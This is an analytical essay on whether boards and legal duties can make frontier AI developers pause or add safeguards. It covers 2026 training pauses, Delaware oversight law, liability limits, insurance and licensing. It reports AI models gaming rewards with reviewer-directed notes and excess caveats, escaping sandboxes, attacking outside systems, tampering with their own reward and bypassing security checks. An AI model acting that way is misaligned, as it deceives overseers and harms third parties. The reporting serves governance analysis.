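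None of these accounts mentions the Safety and Security Committee stopping the release, although blocking releases is its clearest power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had declined in an earlier interview to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* If the committee had privately asked for a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, the public statements could have been the same.

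### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several interruptions, some of them before any break-in became public. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

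The larger interruption came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, for about a month. Engineers had been creating new environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Also in April, the security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

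As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident included no such comparison. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it probably overstates the effect of a few in a normal training run. But it supports the view that time spent fixing reward signals can protect outsiders.

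The April work did not prevent the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic had started looking for them only after OpenAI revealed its own. It then stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the time Anthropic announced the pauses, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

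In its account, Anthropic credits the security team with leading the April effort but doesn't mention its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors who relied on the usual tests might not have asked for a pause anyway. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic decided in November to postpone its next pretraining run, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. This is the clearest case of a developer delaying a frontier run before anything had gone wrong with it. It is also evidence against thezvi's conclusion from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Again, it is unclear whether the board asked for the delay.

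### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made all the summer's pauses after February 2026, when it removed its formal promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions of the policy had committed it to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

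The policy's rules at the time called for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, and for the board to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed those rules, its directors voted to remove the promise, and the trust could object but not veto the change.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Continuing is justified only if it removes more risk elsewhere than it adds, which depends on how much the careful developer influences its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its own model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 4% chance. If the careful developer stops, the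 total risk is 4%. If it continues and its research reduces the rival's risk to 2.5%, the total is about 3.5%, and continuing is safer. If its research reduces the rival's risk only to 3.5%, the total is about 4.5%, and it should have stopped.

Nobody can measure that influence well, and the company making the estimate earns more if its estimate supports continuing. Chris Painter of METR worried in *Time* magazine that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition also offers the least protection in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to hurry.

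Anthropic has since paused anyway, as defenders of the change can point out, but it chose when to pause, what to stop and when to resume. A written promise would have let employees, the trust and outsiders object if Anthropic had chosen differently.

### Did any board make a developer stop?

| Case | Who decided | On what information | Under which power | Known cost | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
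| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | The board | Directors' own experience and a colleague's memo | Right to dismiss the chief executive | Nearly all staff threatened to leave, and three directors lost their seats | A brief reason, then a summary of the review |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Unstated, probably management | The Hugging Face break-in and early tests of Astra | Safety framework, at least in part | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Announcement on 18 August |
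| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Unstated | A model's unauthorised internet access | None cited | 11 days | The pause within days, the restart after three weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unstated | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | None cited | A planned October launch | A statement after a press report |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer 2026 | Unstated | Its own models' break-ins | None cited | Several weeks for some environments | Announcement on 31 August |
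| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | The board, if the company followed its rules | The company's view of its competitors | Right to amend the policy | None immediately | The revised policy |

The 2026 pauses show that a frontier developer can stop despite competition. Both companies gave up research time, and OpenAI gave up a launch, apparently without an order from any government. But the pauses were short, and both companies kept some work going throughout, so the pauses provide little evidence about whether either company would stop for a year.

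The board's role is documented in only two of the six cases. In one, the directors lost to the staff and investors, and in the other, they would have been approving a weaker commitment. Boards may still have had influence in 2026, because managers who expect a committee to refuse a release may withdraw it before the committee has to act. The public record would look the same if nobody had consulted the committee.

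Better records could settle the question. Without describing any model, OpenAI's committee could publish how often each year it required a change or a delay, and how often management had recommended otherwise. It would be stronger evidence than all the pauses of 2026 if the committee even once refused to let management proceed and the company obeyed.

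## Can a board protect people who are not its shareholders?

Directors' normal reason for stopping a project is that it would hurt the company. But some projects would help the company and endanger everybody else. Directors who act only for shareholders won't reject such a project, even if they are fully informed about it.

### A dangerous launch that pays

A hypothetical developer has assets of $50 billion. It can launch a model that will certainly earn $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. Safeguards costing $1 billion would cut that chance to 0.05%. Courts would make the company pay for the damage until its money ran out. Shareholders have limited liability, so they could lose their shares but would not have to pay the rest. The table shows the average result of each choice, excluding benefits to customers.

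| Choice | Shareholders | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 |
| Launch with safeguards | +$0.97 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Launch without safeguards | +$1.48 billion | −$8 billion |

Without safeguards, shareholders have a 99% chance of owning a company worth $52 billion and a 1% chance of owning nothing, for an average of $51.48 billion. Society gains $2 billion and loses an average of $10 billion. The damages the company pays don't change society's total, because they only move money from shareholders to victims.

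Launching without safeguards is the best choice for shareholders and the only one that leaves society worse off. A board loyal to shareholders would approve it even with an accurate risk officer and an honest auditor, because they would only confirm the figures.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation, in which a person or company is "judgment proof" because it can't pay everything a court says it owes. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so engages in too many dangerous activities and takes too little care. The developer in the example would pay for the safeguards only if its assets exceeded about $103 billion.

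That figure is based on strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Shavell found that this gives it a stronger reason to be careful. If courts treated the safeguards as proper care, the threshold would fall to about $98 billion. The difference is small here because the safeguards remove nearly all the danger.

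The leading developers are worth far more than $103 billion, but much of a $1.5 trillion stock market value consists of expected future profits, which could vanish after a disaster and leave little to pay victims. A developer of that size could easily pay for $500 million of damage to hospitals, but the hospitals would have difficulty showing what happened and winning in court. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), point out that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, deals mainly with direct physical harm and generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. They mention that faulty software could cause such losses. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its payment provider might have no claim against the developer.

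### What Delaware's oversight duty requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors must make sure their company has monitoring systems. Later rulings made the duty easy to satisfy. Directors are liable only if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or had one and consciously failed to monitor the company. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains that a shareholder who sues must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their duty. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

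*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, is one of the few cases in which shareholders got past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had growing evidence of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its factories. According to the complaint, managers knew about this evidence but the board didn't. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In September 2014 a manager told directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products, and left the response to management. Eight people fell ill, and three of them died.

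A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell had the procedures that food regulations required and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), it held that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find the directors liable.

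A shareholder in an AI developer could argue that model safety is just as central to its business. But a company with the kind of committee promised in the White House accord would probably have a good defence, even if the committee's reports were poor, because its directors would have tried to oversee safety. Directors take a greater risk if they ignore a known problem. After the break-ins of 2026, those who received a similar warning and did nothing would find it harder to claim ignorance.

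Directors owe the oversight duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the people who ate the ice cream. As at Boeing, any damages from a suit go to the company, so victims benefit only if the threat of being sued makes boards more careful.

Harm to outsiders counts if it is illegal, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. Delaware courts have been unwilling to extend the duty to ordinary business risk. If no law required the safeguards in the example, directors who discussed the launch carefully and approved it would probably have breached nothing. Delaware also lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

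New AI laws can therefore make a board's existing duties stricter. California's law binds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, so their directors have to try to monitor compliance. If a framework required an independent tester to approve changes to reward signals, a board that never asked whether this happened would itself be taking a legal risk.

Pension funds accused Meta's directors of ignoring the company's 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta* reports that the two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before the court had ruled on the directors' oversight. It also reports that a source expected the directors' liability insurance to cover the cost. If it did, the directors had little of their own money at risk.

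### Who can enforce a public benefit?

Delaware law doesn't set how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation should give to shareholders, to other people the company affects and to its stated public purpose. A director satisfies the duty to balance these interests if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of sound judgment could approve.

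In the launch example, directors could lawfully insist on the safeguards even though shareholders would lose about $500 million on average. They might also avoid liability for approving the launch without safeguards if they read the evidence and concluded that the model would do enough good. In practice, the balancing duty protects careful directors more than it forces careless ones to change.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million of its shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's closing price on 23 November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,800 shares, which many investment funds could afford. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which was worth $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26%, qualifies.

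Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The owner of a hacked server therefore can't sue under it, although she may have an ordinary claim for damages. Most of the shareholders who can sue bought their shares to make money, so they are unlikely to object that the company put profit ahead of the public benefit. Directors would rarely have to pay damages anyway, because the law doesn't treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

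Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but its courts have hardly tested the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of other people. No published ruling appears to have held directors liable for striking the wrong balance, so lawyers can only guess how one-sided a board's decision would have to be to breach the duty.

OpenAI has an additional enforcer because a charity controls it. State attorneys general can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose, and California's can also enforce the promises in the 2025 memorandum. An attorney general can sue without owning shares and does not profit from a launch. But the office supervises a very large number of charities and can act only on problems it hears about. No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general have no comparable power over it.

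### Do diversified shareholders already bear the cost?

Many people own shares in hundreds of companies through pension and index funds. If one company harms the others, these investors lose money elsewhere in their portfolios, so a board acting in their interests might already have a reason to prevent the harm.

Armour and Gordon give the example of a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half the shares, and diversified investors who also have $100 million in other companies own the other half. The bank considers a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, which would make the rest of the market fall by 10%.

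The strategy is worth about $200,000 on average to the bank's shareholders as a group, or $100,000 to each half. But the diversified investors also lose 10% × 10% × $100 million = $1 million on average elsewhere, for a net loss of $900,000. The bank's share price would still rise because it reflects only the bank's own profits, so a board that used it to judge what shareholders wanted would be wrong.

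James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, took a similar argument to court in October 2022. He said that Meta's directors had ignored how its business affected shareholders' other investments, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (2022). He also objected that they had rejected shareholder proposals that would have helped to reveal those effects. The harms in his complaint included damage to young people's mental health, according to Midpage's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*.

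In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Judge Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that a company's directors owe duties to its shareholders as investors in that one company. According to the law firm Morris James (2024), McRitchie's theory would require directors to run a company for the good of the whole economy even when this harmed the company.

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) accepts that boards have no duty to consider diversified shareholders' losses outside the company, but argues that they may still be free to do so. Gordon (2023) supports this with an older case, *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, in which a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends and used its share of them to look for oil elsewhere. He asks why directors who can accommodate a controlling shareholder in this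 way could not also accommodate diversified ones.

The argument is weaker for AI than for banking. An index fund that owns part of a developer also owns its suppliers, its customers and many companies that hope to profit from AI, so fast and careless development might look good across the whole portfolio. The fund also records only financial losses at companies it owns, so a teenager's depression or damage to a public hospital barely affects it. Diversified investors also can't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or the founders at Anthropic.

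Where investors do have the votes, their fund managers have little reason to use them. Armour and Gordon note that clients judge fund managers against their competitors. A manager therefore loses few clients in a disaster that hurts every fund equally, but would have to spend time and money to prevent one.

Enriques and Romano would use diversified shareholders' preferences only at "central" companies, where doing so could help limit catastrophes such as financial crises and climate change. Other companies would focus on their own value. If thousands of businesses depended on one developer's model, the developer could reasonably count as central.

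### How the cost reached Meta

McRitchie described harm to young people as falling outside Meta's accounts, but it later appeared in them. In October 2023, a year after he sued, 42 attorneys general accused Meta of knowingly making its products addictive for children and misleading the public about their safety, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Other reports put the maximum at $17.1 billion or $18 billion.

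Meta also agreed to change its products. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They will also be able to choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. This option affects what the system optimises for, and it came from a legal settlement after shareholders spent years trying to raise the issue at annual meetings.

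Meta's directors could have served their shareholders by foreseeing a liability that eventually reached billions of dollars. The rejected proposals would have given them information about it, and fixing the products earlier might have been cheaper.

It might also have been more expensive. Meta's profit in a single quarter was about $16 billion, slightly less than the settlement. Paid in equal instalments, the settlement would cost Meta roughly ten days' profit a year. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Paying later reduces the cost further, because at an interest rate of 8%, a company can cover a dollar due in ten years by setting aside 46 cents today. A director who had predicted the exact bill a decade earlier could still have concluded that the features were worth it to shareholders.

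The final cost to Meta isn't known, because thousands of other cases continue and the time limits may reduce advertising income. The states could make Meta pay only because they had evidence, including testimony from a former insider, Arturo Béjar, that its own studies showed more harm than it admitted. If a developer never measures how a reward signal affects vulnerable users, there may be no such study to use as evidence.

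### Making directors liable for carelessness

Armour and Gordon propose stricter duties for large financial companies whose failure would hurt the wider economy. Managers would have to disclose the company's risks in full to an independent risk committee of the board. Directors would have to oversee how much risk the company took, as well as whether it obeyed the law, and they would be liable for negligence as well as bad faith.

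Managers and controlling shareholders who evaded the committee would have to give up their gains from the risk. Directors would pay an amount linked to their earnings, and insurance couldn't cover all of it. The American Law Institute, a legal reform group, once considered capping directors' liability at three years' fees, which would be about $1.3 million for an outside director of Anthropic. Although that is a tiny fraction of the damage a model might do, most people would read their committee papers carefully to avoid losing it.

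The usual objection is that frightened directors reject good projects, and that judges find it easy to call a decision careless once it has gone wrong. Armour and Gordon accept this for most companies, but think it doesn't apply to a very large bank because its diversified shareholders want it to take less risk. They say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution.

They limited the proposal to finance for reasons that apply only partly to AI. An oil spill harms people directly and can bankrupt the company that caused it, so ordinary liability already has some effect. A bank's failure itself causes wider damage, and governments often rescue the bank. An AI disaster could resemble either. If an agent wrecked a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue. If a widely used model had to be switched off, the damage would come from losing it, and a government might well rescue the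 developer.

Another gap in the proposal is that somebody sues only after the company itself has suffered a large loss. If a break-in cost Hugging Face a great deal and OpenAI very little, OpenAI's directors would not be sued under the proposal.

### Can a mission replace the shareholder?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to make at least some of the people in charge answer to a purpose instead of to investors. Directors who counted everyone's losses equally would reject the launch without safeguards because it costs society $8 billion. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions should lead them to reject it. Anthropic's trust might also lead to a rejection, but the directors it elects may still consider the cost to shareholders.

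Soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that he doubted such structures could hold back the profit motive. He also argued that freeing directors from shareholders doesn't automatically make them act in society's interest. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* described the danger at both companies as "amoral drift", a gradual shift from the mission towards profit. The note argued that people who control scarce money and talent can push a company in that direction regardless of its charter.

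In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had every formal power they needed and still lost to staff and investors within days, which supports both critics. Anthropic's removal in 2026 of its promise to pause also looks like drift, although the company gave safety reasons for it.

Defenders can reply that OpenAI's later arrangements are stronger because state officials can now enforce parts of them. Anthropic has raised enormous sums despite its trust, so investors will evidently accept limits on their power. Both companies also paused training in 2026 at real cost, which companies interested only in profit might not have done. But the pauses are ambiguous evidence, because customers and regulators also wanted the break-ins to stop.

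Tallarita's point about independence is harder to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic elects its trustees, and people harmed by its models can't remove them, so trustees who misjudge what is good for humanity answer to hardly anyone. But unlike shareholders, they have no financial reason to prefer a dangerous launch.

### What would change the calculation?

Governments, courts and insurers can change the figures in the launch example, so that even directors loyal only to shareholders would choose the safeguards.

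Making it easier for victims to win liability suits would help with harms the company can afford to pay for. For larger harms, Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the company, such as a parent company. This could work for Google DeepMind, which is part of a larger group, but not for a developer with no parent. He also considers criminal penalties, since prison can deter a manager who has little money at stake, though imprisonment is costly for society.

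Compulsory insurance would make shareholders' results match society's if the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion and insurers could check its precautions. Without the safeguards, a fair premium would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and the launch would lose money. With them, the premium would be $500 million and the company would make $500 million after all its costs.

If insurers can't check a company's precautions, insurance can make things worse, because a fully insured company has no financial reason to pay for safeguards that don't lower its premium. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Insurers would therefore need the kind of evidence about training that outside evaluators are only starting to get. They also couldn't cover $1 trillion. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and share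 a pool of roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at about that level.

A government could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes companies willing and able to pay for the average harm they cause. In AI, the requirement would also protect the largest developers from competition.

**Fines.** Shareholders gain about $500 million on average when the company skips the safeguards. If regulators catch half of such cases, the fine has to be more than $1 billion to remove that gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small, but the European Union's limit of 3% of turnover could be enough for the biggest developers. Regulators can impose a fine for missing safeguards before anyone is hurt, while the company still has money.

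**Licensing.** A regulator could refuse to let the company launch without the safeguards. This would work even if the company could never pay for a disaster, provided the regulator knew which safeguards were needed. The threat of losing a licence can also make a company pay more than courts would order. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the American government let BP, the oil company that had hired the rig, know that it might lose permission to drill. Armour and Gordon think this is probably why BP "voluntarily" set up a fund to compensate victims, including for financial losses. By 2013, the disaster had cost BP $42.7 billion.

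**Agreements between competitors.** Suppose that delaying a launch by three months would save a developer $500 million in accident costs. It would lose $3 billion of business to a rival if it delayed alone, but each would lose only $200 million if both delayed. A board loyal to shareholders would refuse to delay alone but should agree to a joint delay. Each company could do better still by promising to wait and then launching first, so somebody has to check that they keep the agreement. Competition law may also prevent rivals from making such an agreement without a government's involvement.

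Under Meta's settlement, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the default limit for minors falls from two hours to one, and Meta pays more. Meta (2026) argues that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day, so limits at one company would partly shift their use to other apps. This argument serves Meta's interests, but it is also true. The settlement accounts for it while still requiring Meta to act first.

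### Where a board can manage alone

In the launch example, the safeguards would save shareholders about $490 million on average, so a board loyal to shareholders would pay up to that much for them. Society would gain from paying up to $9.5 billion. Better review can ensure that directors approve every safeguard that costs less than about $490 million, but only a board with a wider duty, or outside pressure, will make the company pay for safeguards that cost between that amount and $9.5 billion.

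Many of the failures described earlier probably had cheap remedies. For example, raising the coding agent's penalty for bypassing security checks would have cost the company little. Monitoring every test in which a model uses tools costs more, but probably less than a series of break-ins that alarm customers and attract regulators. Directors who receive honest reports can deal with such risks, and with most breaches of existing law, without caring about anyone but shareholders.

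Board review by itself does much less when a risk is profitable and the company would never pay for the harm. The damage may exceed the company's assets, as in the example, or be spread over millions of people who each lose too little to sue. If a chat model made its users slightly more hostile to the people around them, the harm might never be provable in court. One board also cannot do much about a risk that comes from competition if its company would lose most of its customers by slowing down alone.
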